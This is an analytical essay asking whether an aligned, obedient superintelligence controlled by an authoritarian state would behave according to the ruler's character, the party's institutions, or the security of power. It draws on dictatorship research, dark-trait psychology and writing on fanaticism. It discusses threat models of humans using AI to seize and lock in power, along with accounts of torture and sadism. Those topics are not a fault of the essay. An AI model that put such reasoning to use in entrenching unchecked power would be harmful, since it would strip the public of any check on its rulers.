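# One Dictator or a Ruling Party in Control of an Aligned Superintelligence

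## What is being compared

An authoritarian state is one whose government does not depend on winning fair elections. In some of these states, one man sets policy and appoints officials. In others, the leaders of a party decide together and can remove the man at the top. Political scientists have studied this difference for decades, mostly to learn which regimes last, which start wars and which grow rich. It raises another question if an authoritarian state builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. If the AI does what its owners want, would the outcome depend on the ruler's psychology, or on the party and institutions around him?

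### Alignment as obedience

In this report, an AI is aligned when it does what its controllers intend. A controller is the person or body whose instructions the AI follows. People also use "aligned" for an AI that serves humanity or has good values of its own, but the definition used here requires neither. Althaus and Baumann (2020) use this narrower sense in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* when they ask readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with "aligned AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can do).

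A system that does what its ruler intends can carry out the same order in very different ways for different rulers. If a ruler orders it to "end the strike in the northern mines" because he wants the coal moving again, and he would count dead miners as a failure, the system works out a wage offer the miners will accept and finds the money for it. If another ruler gives the same system the same order because he wants to frighten the miners in the south, it identifies the organisers from their phone records, sends the police to arrest them in front of their families, and circulates the pictures. The system hasn't malfunctioned in either case. Making it more capable would not bring the two outcomes closer together, because it would only get better at doing what its controller intends.

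If some members of a ruling committee want to settle with an opponent and others want to punish him as a warning, the committee has no single intention until a rule determines whose wishes count. The rule might require a majority or unanimity, or it might let any member with access to the system give it orders. A committee differs from a single dictator as a controller partly because it needs such a rule.

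The assumption of alignment also sets aside the danger that the AI escapes control and ignores both ruler and party, which would leave little to compare.

### Kinds of autocracy

In 1999 the political scientist Barbara Geddes proposed sorting dictatorships by who holds power. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), Geddes, Wright and Frantz extended the scheme to 280 regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million inhabitants. They classify regimes by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus: a ruling party in a party dictatorship, a royal family in a monarchy, the armed forces as an institution in a military regime, and a narrower group centred on one man in a personalist dictatorship. Some regimes are hybrids, and a few fit none of these categories. In South Africa before 1994, for example, leaders had to win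 competitive elections, but most of the population could not vote.

The scheme classifies dictatorships by who holds power rather than by the leader's military rank or party membership. A general who has cowed his fellow officers counts as a personalist dictator. To decide whether he has, the coders ask, among other things, who controls the security apparatus and whether he has had other officers killed or jailed. A rival data set classifies any dictatorship as military if the dictator ever served in the military, which puts the head of a junta and an army strongman in the same category. In the first scheme, a regime counts as party rule only if the party can at times constrain the leader, so a country can have a ruling party with congresses, a newspaper and millions of members and still be a personalist dictatorship.

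Party rule also does not mean rule by the party's millions of members. Geddes and colleagues define the leadership group as the small set of people who actually make the most important decisions, and they do not believe that most members of dictatorial parties influence policy or the choice of leader. The comparison is therefore between rule by one person and rule by a few, and both exclude most of the population from decisions. A junta and a strongman's inner circle might be equally small, but they differ in whether the other members can limit what the leader does.

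Some evidence suggests that the categories reflect a real difference. Among leaders who lost office, 69 percent of personalist dictators went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed, compared with 37 percent of the leaders of party dictatorships. Party dictatorships were the most common type for most of the period after 1946, but they fell by about half at the end of the Cold War, while the share of personalist regimes rose steadily until the two types were almost equally common.

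### Personalism as a matter of degree

Sorting dictatorships into types misses shifts of power within a regime that keeps the same label. Milan Svolik, another scholar of dictatorship, objected that the usual categories "are neither mutually exclusive nor collectively exhaustive", and that nobody can say objectively when a party regime has become a personalist one, because the labels describe different aspects of politics. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda quote him with approval in *Personalism in Dictatorships* and treat personalism as a trait that every dictatorship has to some extent and that can change during a single leader's time in office. They define personalism as the degree to which the dictator personally controls the levers of power, unrestrained by the bodies that might veto him, above all the military high command and the party's executive committee.

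Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers look for things a leader does. The index that Escribà-Folch and Timoneda use has eight indicators. Four concern the party and civilian offices:

- whether access to high office depends on personal loyalty to the leader
- whether he created a new support party after taking power
- whether he controls appointments to the party's executive committee
- whether that committee is missing or a mere rubber stamp

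The other four concern armed force:

- whether he personally controls the security apparatus
- whether he promotes loyal officers or pushes others into retirement
- whether he has set up a paramilitary unit or guard that answers to him
- whether he imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial

A statistical model then turns the answers into a score between 0 and 1 for each year, much as an examiner infers a pupil's ability from right and wrong answers. On this measure, personalism typically rises fast in a leader's first years and levels off after about twenty years. Few leaders last that long, and half of those in the data are gone within five years.

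Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* (2021), used dozens of features of dictatorships to find three dimensions that vary over time: party dominance, military rule and personalism. If these dimensions are separate, a regime can score high on more than one. Rule by one dictator and rule by a party can then overlap, since a state may have a strong party that does whatever one man tells it.

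The scores are less precise than their decimal places imply. In *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective* (2018), Song and Wright, who built a similar index from ten items, explain that once a leader meets a criterion, for example by purging senior officers, the coders mark it as met for the rest of his time in office. The index therefore records gains in power better than losses. Some researchers still split the scale in two for convenience. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu do so in *The Personalist Penalty* (2025) to compare economic growth, but they concede that a yes-or-no threshold discards information and that most of the underlying measures have no natural cutoff.

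Four cases will recur, and they fall at roughly known points between personal and collective rule. Stalin after 1937 is near the personal end. Gill (2019), in *Dictators and Leadership*, would call him a "dominant" dictator, one more powerful than all his colleagues combined, and dates that power from as early as 1934. The Politburo (the party's top committee) under Leonid Brezhnev, Soviet leader from 1964 to 1982, belongs towards the collective end, though *The USSR Oligarchy or Dictatorship*, an article from about 1971, found no clear answer in Soviet history to whether collective or individual leadership was the norm. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had a ruling party, yet Blattman and colleagues use it as a standard example of personalist dictatorship, in contrast to Mexico and Singapore under their long-governing parties. The Kims of North Korea are well above average on the scale, although Song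 and Wright's data end in 2010, before Kim Jong-un took over. Kim Il-sung had personal control of the security apparatus by 1956, and the party was a rubber stamp by 1968.

Stalin and Brezhnev led the same party in the same state, which shows how little one can learn about a regime from its name. Even at the personal end of the scale, rule is not quite absolute. Gill argues that a dictator with overwhelming power still cannot deal with everything himself, so he depends on colleagues who run the ministries and the police, and this gives them some room of their own. Svolik uses a different test to mark the far end of the scale. According to Sino-NK's *Svoliking in the High Grass* (2014), a dictator's rule is "contested" as long as the threat of rebellion by his allies keeps him in check, and becomes full autocracy only when he has a monopoly of practical power. The article's example is Kim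 Il-sung. Hardly anyone can date this change precisely.

### Dark traits, malevolence and sadism

None of these scales measures a ruler's personality. Researchers turn to personality psychology for that, particularly to the dark triad, three traits that tend to occur together. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends, with little interest in whether it is right. Narcissism combines an inflated sense of self-importance with a craving for admiration. Psychopathy involves callousness, a lack of guilt and empathy, and a tendency to reckless or antisocial behaviour. Researchers often add sadism, pleasure in the suffering of others, and call the four traits the dark tetrad.

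All four traits come in degrees. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on how to define and measure them, describes the clinical cutoff for psychopathy as fairly arbitrary and puts the share of the general population above it at 2 percent or more. In psychopathy, callousness and impulsivity tend to go together, which is mildly reassuring because people who cannot control themselves would struggle to win and keep power. Althaus and Baumann worry most about the exceptions, people who are cold and manipulative but control their impulses well.

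Malevolence is the broader term. *What is malevolence?* defines it as a tendency to disvalue, or fail to value, the well-being of others. This covers two attitudes that would lead to very different behavior in a ruler with a superintelligence. A ruler who gives other people's well-being no value will harm them when they are in his way or when looking after them takes resources he wants for something else. Otherwise, he may let them prosper. A ruler who gives it negative value wants them to suffer and will spend resources to make that happen. The two might be hard to tell apart in a poor country with a clumsy police force. But a superintelligence that can produce almost anything cheaply would remove most of the first ruler's reasons to hurt people, and the practical limits on how much the second can hurt them.

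The same distinction separates sadism from cruelty used as a means. Althaus and Baumann apply "malevolent" both to someone who takes pleasure in watching torture and to someone who kills former friends to consolidate his power. It is reasonable to fear both for most purposes, but the killer wants power and would presumably accept another way of getting it, whereas the sadist wants the pain itself. Experiments partly support this, since they find that sadistic people care whether the victim is really suffering and are not satisfied by the appearance of suffering or the chance to be aggressive. A workable test is whether a ruler would still order the cruelty if he could get the same result without it. An interrogator who tortures to uncover plots no longer needs torture once an AI can uncover them for him.

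The test is harder to apply to real rulers. Stalin reportedly gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims, but the instructions alone don't show whether he wanted confessions or enjoyed the thought of the torture. Althaus and Baumann think he was malevolent, but admit that judging the personality of people long dead is always uncertain.

A ruler with dark traits can still sincerely believe in his doctrine. Stalin risked his life and freedom for communism more than once before he had any power. A ruler's devotion to his doctrine is therefore poor evidence that he is kind, but it would affect what he told an obedient AI to do, because his orders would come from his convictions as well as his temperament.

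### Three questions and three views

It helps to break the problem into parts: who gets control, how many share it, and whether a bad choice can be reversed.

The question of who gets control is partly about what the winners want and partly about how the state came to pick them. The number who share control is the number who can stop an order by refusing, which may be far smaller than the number who sit in the ruling body. A politburo of twelve that never refuses an order amounts to one controller. A choice is reversible if colleagues can overrule or remove the person who made it, or if successors can undo it later. Lock-in is the usual term for a situation in which no one can displace a set of rulers or values any longer.

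Two regimes can be similar in how many people share control but differ in whether the party regains power after the leader dies. Mao and Kim Il-sung both reached levels of personal power well above the average for dictators on Song and Wright's index, so their regimes look similar in how many people shared control. When Mao died in 1976, the party leadership arrested his wife and her allies, and personalism in China fell. In North Korea, Kim's son succeeded him on his death in 1994, and the party did not recover its power.

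There are three competing views about what would determine how a regime in control of an aligned superintelligence behaves. The first, close to that of Althaus and Baumann, is that the ruler's character would, because a dictator would have nobody left to check his worst inclinations. The second, which draws on work like that of Svolik and of Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, is that the institution would, because what a leader dares to do depends on whether the people around him can credibly threaten to remove him. The third is that the security of power matters more than who holds it, so a dictator and a committee equally safe from overthrow would behave in much the same way.

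## The view that the ruler's character decides

People who think the ruler's character decides the outcome usually start with Hitler, Stalin and Mao. All three appear to have had strong dark traits, and few people around them could refuse an order. Between them, they had a direct part in the Second World War, the Holocaust, the Great Terror and the famine of the Great Leap Forward. Althaus and Baumann imagine such a man with both an aligned AI and mind uploading, a hypothetical way of copying a mind onto a computer so that its owner never has to die.

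They never number their steps, but the argument comes down to four premises:

1. Malevolent people reach the top of authoritarian states more often than they would by chance.
2. Where nobody can restrain a ruler, his traits shape what the state does.
3. An obedient superintelligence removes the practical limits on what he can do.
4. Most of the expected harm comes from the few worst people who might rule.

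If all four are true, the main question about a regime with a superintelligence is who commands it, and a ruling party matters only so far as it keeps the worst people from commanding it. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists the problem as "sometimes recommended", below the charity's top priorities, because the charity knows of fewer good openings for work on it. That ranking is a judgement about careers and does not settle whether the argument is right.

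### How malevolent people get to the top

The first premise depends on two claims, that malevolent people want power more and that they are better at getting it. *What is malevolence?* gives some evidence for both. All four dark traits appear to be associated with a stronger desire for power, and people with few scruples have more options than rivals who won't lie or betray. Narcissists also tend to make a good first impression. But impulsive psychopaths are more likely to end up in prison, in psychiatric wards or homeless, so the premise holds mainly for those with better self-control, or in places where recklessness is an advantage. Althaus and Baumann think that unstable states without the rule of law favour malevolent people, since anyone reluctant to murder or betray is at a disadvantage there.

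The premise also depends on other people failing to see the danger in time. Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, and Churchill recalled that mistake when he said he didn't think he was wrong to trust Stalin. Althaus and Baumann admit that some such statements may have been diplomacy. The colleagues who promote a future dictator are a better test than foreign statesmen, because they have often known him for years.

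A weaker version of the view is that there would be some risk of getting a bad ruler even if rulers were no more malevolent than anyone else. The essay cites a pooled analysis of 16 samples that put psychopathy at about 4.5 percent of adults in Western countries, or 1.2 percent when measured with a checklist that gives heavy weight to criminal behaviour. These figures come mostly from democracies, and selection for rulers in a state like North Korea might be so strong that the share of psychopaths in the general population hardly matters.

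The first premise gives no reason to prefer a committee to a dictator. If a ruthless contest selects ruthless people, the other members of the politburo may well be ruthless too. Althaus and Baumann worry about "a small group of such individuals", for example the inner circle of an autocratic state, as well as about one man.

### The person who takes over is not a random draw

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note he describes as rough, Davidson (2025) considers someone who uses AI to seize the whole world. People vary enormously in how well they treat others. Most want ordinary things such as love, pleasure and friendship, and presumably few would try to rule everyone. If those who would try come mostly from the bad end of the range, those who succeed will on average be much worse than the general population, and the more people vary, the larger this gap will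 be. Davidson expects the winner to be self-obsessed, with dark-triad traits.

He also says that whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for the law and for other people's freedom than on what they want the world to become. A revolutionary who cares about strangers but thinks his cause is too important to be bound by rules could therefore seize power as readily as a crook.

The argument is strongest for an official who pushes his colleagues aside to command the AI alone. It is weaker for a general secretary who is already in office when the scientists finish building it. He rose through decades of promotion, which may have favoured loyalty or patience as much as a wish to rule the world, and the rest of his committee rose in much the same way.

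### From traits to policy

A dark temperament harms the public only if it gets into policy. Althaus and Baumann's best evidence for the second premise is that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxist-Leninist ideology but did far less harm. However, the institutions also differed. Stalin's successors had colleagues who could remove them, as Khrushchev's did in 1964. The comparison therefore fits the view that restraint matters about as well as the view that character matters.

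They think a leader's personality "can plausibly make a substantial difference", at least in autocracies. This is a much weaker claim than saying that personality decides the outcome, and the argument for the stronger claim depends on the superintelligence.

Stalin's power had practical limits that did not come from the party. He needed interrogators, clerks and soldiers who would turn up for work, he could read only so many files, and he died in 1953. An obedient superintelligence could do the work of the interrogators and clerks, and it might find a way to keep a dictator alive. Even so, the third premise is true only if the dictator alone commands the system and no longer needs the generals and officials who used to keep him in power. People disagree about whether either condition would hold.

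If this is true, the ruler's character matters more, but the result needn't be terrible. Davidson thinks that a man who used cruelty only as a means might behave better once his power is secure. His behavior would then depend on what he wants for its own sake, which for many unpleasant people may be fairly harmless, such as palaces and applause.

The fourth premise is that expected harm is spread very unevenly across possible rulers. Suppose ten people are equally likely to end up in control, and nine of them would do one unit of harm each, while the tenth would do a thousand. The tenth accounts for about 99 percent of the expected harm. Halving the harm the other nine would do barely changes the total, but halving the tenth person's chance of power nearly halves it. Althaus and Baumann reason this way about genetic screening of embryos. They don't advocate screening in itself, but if it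 happens anyway, they would want it to reduce the number of people in roughly the top percentile for dark traits, even if the average hardly moved.

It is hard to tell from history whether harm is so lopsided, because death tolls depend on the size of the country as well as on the ruler. Pol Pot killed a larger share of Cambodia's people than Mao did of China's, but far fewer people in total. The premise also depends on the first one. If the worst rulers come from the worst hundredth of humanity, and character has no bearing on who gets power, then it was very unlikely that Hitler, Stalin and Mao would all rule large states within a generation.

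### Why sadism worries them most

Davidson's hopeful point doesn't cover a ruler who hurts people for pleasure or revenge. A sadist who cares whether his victims really suffer would not accept a convincing imitation of suffering. Althaus and Baumann therefore treat permanent rule by such a man as a suffering risk (a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale), as well as the loss of a good future.

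Revenge and pleasure are often hard to separate. Hitler ordered the men who had plotted to kill him in 1944 to be hanged with piano wire and the hangings to be filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, he loved the film and watched it over and over.

The wish to see somebody suffer is also fairly common. *What is malevolence?* cites a survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries, in which nearly 17 percent agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. More than a fifth said they would take a punch if someone they disliked would get two. Most of them were presumably thinking of particular enemies, and agreeing with a survey statement doesn't require acting on it. But a dictator has usually made many enemies by old age, and an obedient AI could find all of them.

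How much harm a sadistic ruler might do depends heavily on whether he needs to see or hear about the suffering. If his pleasure comes from knowing about particular victims, his time and attention limit how many he will bother with. The only limit is what the AI can build if he wants the suffering to exist whether or not he learns of it. *What is malevolence?* leaves this as an open research question, and the answer may affect the size of the danger more than the number of sadists does.

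Some readers have replied that sadistic leaders may not much increase other existential risks, such as human extinction. Hitler seems to have been wary of the idea that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and Stalin avoided a third world war. A sadist who wants to keep ruling has the same reasons for caution as anyone else, and open sadism makes enemies, which may keep some sadists out of power. But Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's industry and bridges in March 1945, so a leader facing defeat may abandon this caution. It is hard to attribute that order to sadism in particular, since psychopathy is the dark trait with the clearest link to extreme risk-taking. Althaus and Baumann themselves call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad dangers such as war "fairly weak".

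The reply seems right, but it offers little reassurance in this case. A sadist is dangerous mainly because of what he would do after securing power, and a ruler with an aligned superintelligence has more or less secured it.

### Ideology and circumstance

The great crimes of the twentieth century came out of wars, revolutions and doctrines that marked whole classes or races as enemies. Someone who knew about these but nothing about the men in charge might still have predicted mass killing. In response to this objection, Althaus and Baumann concede that extremist ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger impact on history than individual personalities. They also accept that power tends to corrupt, so some rulers may have become malevolent only after they gained it.

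One of their reasons for studying personality anyway is that tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for political stability and the rule of law. That may be a good way to choose a research topic, but it has no bearing on what causes atrocities. Their other replies do:

- People with dark traits are more drawn to extremism and political violence, so part of what looks like the effect of ideology may be the effect of character.
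- Doctrines leave room for interpretation, and malevolent leaders can make an existing one harsher, as happened with Stalinism and Maoism.
- Psychopathy is a strong predictor of murder, including planned murder, and if character helps to explain one killing, it presumably helps to explain a million.

The analogy with murder is shaky for past dictators. A murderer can act alone, but the Holocaust took the work of a great many people, most of whom were probably not much like Hitler. The analogy fits better when a superintelligence, rather than other people, carries out the ruler's orders, because the ruler is then closer to a lone murderer than Hitler was.

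Ideology still matters, though. A superintelligence might end the poverty and foreign threats that push some rulers into violence, but it wouldn't by itself change a ruler's belief that heretics deserve to suffer. A man with no taste for cruelty could give a terrible order because he believed it was just. If "character" includes such convictions, the claim that character decides what a single ruler does with a machine that carries out his intentions is nearly true by definition. Althaus and Baumann don't show the more interesting claim, that dark traits are a better guide to his orders than his creed is.

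### Diagnosis after the fact

A good part of the apparent link between dark traits and atrocities could come from where historians look for evidence. A historian explaining a purge will search the leader's letters and his colleagues' memoirs for signs of cruelty, and will probably find some, but few people search as hard through the papers of a leader who did well. Althaus and Baumann raise this problem themselves in a footnote.

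Their examples of better autocrats have the same weakness. They name Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew, Juan Carlos of Spain, Gorbachev and Marcus Aurelius as men who rose within rather autocratic systems, enacted fairly beneficial policies and seemed to have kinder personalities. But people may think these men were kinder because they approve of the policies, and some of the evidence about Marcus Aurelius's personality comes from a book he wrote himself.

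There are two replies. The better one is that some of the evidence does not depend on death tolls. Stalin turned against old friends and reportedly ordered victims' loved ones to watch them being tortured, which would count against a man who had otherwise governed well. The other reply is that malevolent people with good self-control hide what they are like, which would explain why others recognise them late. This may be true, but if the most dangerous people look normal until they have power, a clean record is weak evidence of good character, and it becomes hard to say what finding would count against the view.

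It would help if raters judged leaders from records of their lives before they took power, without knowing whose records they were reading. Althaus and Baumann would like to develop measures of malevolence that a clever liar couldn't cheat, perhaps with brain imaging. In 2020 they thought this would probably require substantial scientific progress. A dictator would also have to agree to take the test.

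## The view that the institution decides

Political scientists' models of dictatorship mostly leave out the ruler's character. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reviews models that give dictators the same motives as elected politicians. Both want to stay in office, enrich themselves and advance their beliefs, but fewer people can stop a dictator. If that is right, even a perfect test for malevolence would be little help in predicting what a politburo would do with a superintelligence. It would be more useful to know who could remove the general secretary, and whether they would realize in time that they needed to.

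This view can be hopeful or gloomy. A party might restrain a cruel leader through regular meetings, control of appointments and the threat of dismissal. But if the harm comes from the party's doctrine and its interest in staying in power, a mild leader would change little.

### How allies lose their hold on a ruler

*Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) describes a dictator who shares power with a ruling coalition of generals, police chiefs and party officials whose support he needs. No court will enforce their bargain over who controls what, so if he breaks it, the coalition can only try to overthrow him. By Svolik's count, which Gehlbach and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and about a third involved open violence.

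The ruler's office gives him chances to take more than his share. He might replace the commander of the garrison near the capital with an old friend. His allies can't tell whether he did it to gain power or because the old commander was corrupt. If they staged a coup over every suspicious appointment, they would often risk their lives for nothing, so they let some pass. The ruler knows this and can risk small power grabs. Each one that succeeds makes him stronger and a later coup less likely to work.

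Suppose going along with the ruler is worth 5 to each ally, a successful coup is worth 10 and a failed one is worth nothing. A coup is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 50 percent. If that chance starts at 80 percent and each power grab by the ruler lowers it by ten percentage points, it is 60 percent after two grabs, and the allies would still attempt a coup. After four it is 40 percent, and they would go along with him even if they now know exactly what he has been doing.

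Svolik (2012) calls a dictatorship "contested" while the ruler's allies can credibly threaten a coup, and "established" once they no longer can. An established autocrat may keep his politburo, and its members may hate him, but they obey because they expect a coup to fail. Many rulers lose power before they become established. Svolik uses the same reasoning to explain why some dictators rule for decades while other regimes change leaders at regular intervals.

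None of this requires an unusually wicked ruler. A man who merely fears his colleagues has reason to make the same grabs.

### What regular meetings change

Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that a ruler can benefit from accepting a committee that might restrain him, because such bodies make the regime more stable. If the rules require the politburo to meet every week and vote on every senior military appointment, an ally doesn't have to guess the ruler's motives. He can see when the ruler skips a vote, and he knows that his colleagues can see it too. Small power grabs become harder to disguise, and the allies are less likely to overthrow an innocent ruler over a misunderstanding.

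*Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* similarly argues that a dictator who credibly shares power with his clique has less to fear from conspiracies, coups and rebellions. Party control of appointments helps make the sharing credible. Officials have less reason to plot when they expect the party to promote them in due course than when their careers depend on the ruler's mood.

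Secrecy is only part of the problem. When a dictator arrests a rival, the other insiders usually know, and they may still do nothing because they doubt they would win or that anyone would join them. The World (2022), reporting on research by Leber and colleagues, describes an "old guard" of senior figures whose experience and personal followings let them restrain an autocrat, but often only if they trust one another and coordinate. Svolik's model therefore explains early, ambiguous power grabs better than open purges. Regular meetings should also help a little with trust, but frightened insiders can meet every week without learning what the others think.

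### Which institutions restrain anyone

Even dictators without a legislature or a party often keep a ruling council or politburo, so the existence of such a body is weak evidence that a leader is constrained. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a leader only when they give other members of the elite access to the state. Access strengthens people who might challenge him and limits his discretion over power and resources. A defence minister with his own standing in the army may have both effects, unlike a congress that only approves the leader's decisions.

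*Constraining Dictatorship* uses Tanzania as its example. Tanzania's constitution limits presidents to two terms and makes the vice president the successor if the president dies or can no longer serve. Since independence, every president has kept a working cabinet of senior party figures and has regularly appointed others to the key posts, including the vice presidency and the defence ministry. A named successor matters partly because anyone who wants the president gone knows who would replace him, and because the successor has his own reasons to defend the rules.

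The evidence in Meng's book covers 46 countries in Sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2010, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute at Stanford, and may not carry over well to a communist politburo. Meng also mainly asks which regimes last, and a stable regime can treat its people very badly. Her work is better evidence that some institutions restrain leaders than that restrained leaders do less harm.

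Still, her distinction also applies to a superintelligence. A clause in the party charter about "collective leadership of AI" would resemble the applauding congress. A rule that the system accepts no major order without a second person's key would resemble the defence ministry, as long as the leader could not replace that person at will.

### Do institutions only reflect who is strong?

The main objection to the hopeful version is that the rules may result from restraint rather than cause it. Meng's findings give this objection some support. Reviewing her book, Wescott (2021) writes that leaders who are strong relative to other elites when they take power can rule on their personal instincts, and that leaders accept constraints when their rivals could credibly rebel. The strong rivals come before the rules, so perhaps they would have restrained the leader even without a constitution.

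China seems to support this. The publisher's description of Svolik's 2012 book lists China as a country that had regular, institutionalised leadership changes, but Egorov and Sonin (2024) write that its government has since eliminated the restrictions on the paramount leader's power.

Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) built a model, which Gehlbach and colleagues summarise, in which a leader can be restrained without any institutions. Four men might have power scores of 3, 4, 5 and 10. Any group can eliminate the others if its combined score is higher, and the survivors divide the spoils according to their scores. The man with 10 can't beat the other three together, since they total 12, but he can beat any two of them. None of the three will side with him, because he would turn on his partners next, so they combine to eliminate him. After that they leave one another alone. Any two could eliminate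 the third, but the stronger of the two could then eliminate the weaker.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that this roughly matches the fate of Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's former police chief, whom the rest of the Politburo eliminated after Stalin died. If a fifth man with a score of 20, representing Stalin, joins the group, nobody is eliminated. The other four total 22 and could overthrow him, but the man with 10, representing Beria, refuses because he knows he would be next. Beria is therefore safe while Stalin lives, and his refusal helps protect Stalin. The scores are invented to fit the story, but the logic doesn't depend on formal rules.

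A decent reply to the objection is that everyone in the model knows everyone else's strength, while real politburo members have to guess. Two committees with the same balance of power could end up with different leaders because one met weekly and caught a power grab that the other missed.

Institutions can also change the balance of power. Appointing a rival as defence minister raises the rival's score. Paine, who also models these bargains, calls this a "threat-enhancing effect" because a deal that gives rivals a share of power also makes them better able to overthrow the ruler. This helps explain why a ruler might refuse such a deal, which he would have no reason to do if institutions only reflected existing strength.

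Finally, rules can outlive the people who bargained over them. According to New Books Network's summary of Meng's book, dictators who bring other elites into the inner circle create regimes that can survive their founders, because a clear line of succession avoids a power struggle. Meng opens *Accessing the State* with Montesquieu's remark that at first "leaders mold institutions, whereas afterwards institutions mold leaders".

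The reply works for a contested dictatorship but not for an established one, where the leader can rewrite or ignore the rules. Boix and Svolik accept that institutions break down when power within the coalition shifts too far. Good rules can keep a leader from becoming established, but they are unlikely to undo his dominance afterward. It would therefore matter a great deal whether the leader was already established when the regime got a superintelligence. The AI's effect on the allies' threat of a coup would also matter, since a coup needs soldiers and the AI might replace them.

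### When the party itself is the danger

The threat of removal restrains kind leaders too. A party that can stop its chairman from ordering a massacre can probably also stop him from closing its prison camps. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev because they thought his reforms had gone too far. They failed, but a better organised party might have succeeded.

A disciplined party can commit large crimes without a sadist at its head. Under its doctrine, some group are enemies who deserve to suffer or die. Members who want to rise have to profess the doctrine, and they compete to show their loyalty by taking harsher positions and denouncing anyone who hesitates. The ruling committee may then vote for something that most of its members would never have proposed alone. One official draws up the lists, another arranges the trains and a third guards the prisoners.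 Some of these officials believe in the doctrine and others act from ambition or fear, but none of them has to enjoy the cruelty.

The fullest recent case for worrying about such movements is *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay that Althaus wrote with others. They define fanaticism by a "fanatical triad":

- absolute certainty about facts and morals
- a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them"
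- a willingness to use any means, including mass violence

A movement is most dangerous when it has high levels of hatred, certainty and willingness to use violence. Someone who hates his enemies but doubts his own theory might still change his mind, and someone who is certain and hateful but won't use violence does much less damage.

They count fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, the exceptions being King Leopold's Congo and the First World War. Across all the mass violence they classified, fanatical actors accounted for 69 percent of deaths and totalitarian regimes for 60 percent, with a large overlap. They made the classifications themselves, and did so after the killings, when it is easier to recognise a movement as fanatical. They say they are not historians and remain unsure about many of the classifications.

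These figures don't separate the party's effect from the leader's. A large share of the deaths occurred under Hitler, Stalin and Mao, the same three rulers cited by those who think character decides. The essay also states that leaders of fanatical movements "almost always exhibit highly elevated dark traits". Lenin may be an exception, but one doubtful case is weak evidence. He advocated "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" more than a decade before he took power, and the essay lists him among the fanatics who built totalitarian states, but not among its examples of leaders with dark traits. The essay's comparison of North and South Korea has a similar problem, because the North has had both a fanatical ideology and a single ruling family.

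Althaus and his co-authors also give beliefs more weight than institutions. They think fanatics create totalitarian systems more than such systems create fanatics. If so, the doctrine decides the outcome, and the party matters because it teaches the doctrine and puts it into practice. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one co-author calls the concentration of all power in a vanguard party a core feature of Marxism-Leninism rather than a departure from it. A doctoral student in sociology objects in the same comments that the danger often comes without open zealotry, from ways of reasoning that people inside institutions have come to see as normal. This would make a party of careerists dangerous too. It might apply to the Chinese Communist Party, since the essay estimates that most of its members are careerists and perhaps 5 to 25 percent are true believers.

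The claim that a mild leader changes little looks too strong, since the Soviet party kept its doctrine after Stalin but did far less harm. The weaker claim, that a committee with no sadists could still use a superintelligence to do something terrible, is much harder to dismiss. Althaus suggested in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that a fanatic may take no pleasure in suffering and still think that justice requires it. An AI that made the enemy harmless wouldn't satisfy him, because he wants the guilty punished.

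Some members of the public share this attitude. The fanaticism essay reports a survey of 1,084 people that counted those who agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever, who separately chose "forever" as the proper length of unbearable pain for such people, and who thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. Between 11 and 14 percent met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 percent did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The national figures are rough, because about a thousand respondents were spread over at least six countries, and the questions were hypothetical. But a committee of ten drawn at random from these populations would quite often contain one or two such people, and they would probably be more common among leaders chosen by a fanatical party.

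A cynical dictator could be the safer choice in that case. In an exchange with a critic of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, co-author Althaus compares fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want power but have no reason of their own to inflict endless suffering. A conqueror might also accept a compromise or change his mind. Althaus adds that when there is plenty for everyone, people will argue less about practical questions, such as how to create jobs, and more of their disagreements will be about ultimate values.

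## The view that security of power matters more than who holds it

Davidson suggested that a man who was cruel only as a means to an end might behave better once his power was secure. Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, extends this to nearly everyone who might plausibly control a superintelligence (ASI). He thinks powerful people have only modestly worse temperaments than average, that complete safety would make most of them kinder, and that they would keep improving for as long as they ruled. If he is right, it matters most whether the person commanding the AI still has anything to fear.

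### Why past rulers were cruel

Herd attributes most of the harm rulers have done to their circumstances. Most monarchs risked death and torture for themselves and their families if they lost power. A ruler in that position has good reason to strike at rivals first, and years of doing so make him worse.

Rulers also acted on bad information, because their advisers had good reason to flatter them. A Soviet regional party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he reduced production for years. Herd believes that famines caused by mismanagement have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has, depending on how one counts deaths that a ruler didn't want but was willing to accept. That ratio looks too high. The Nazis murdered about six million Jews, so mismanagement would have to have killed more than sixty million people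 even if no other dictator had killed anyone on purpose. Most estimates of deaths in the Great Leap Forward famine, the largest such famine, are well below that.

The last cause is competition for resources. King Leopold's agents brutalised the Congolese for rubber, and Russian nobles would have impoverished themselves by freeing their serfs. (Herd says that everything he knows about late Russian serfdom comes from asking two AI models, so the serfs don't add much to his case.)

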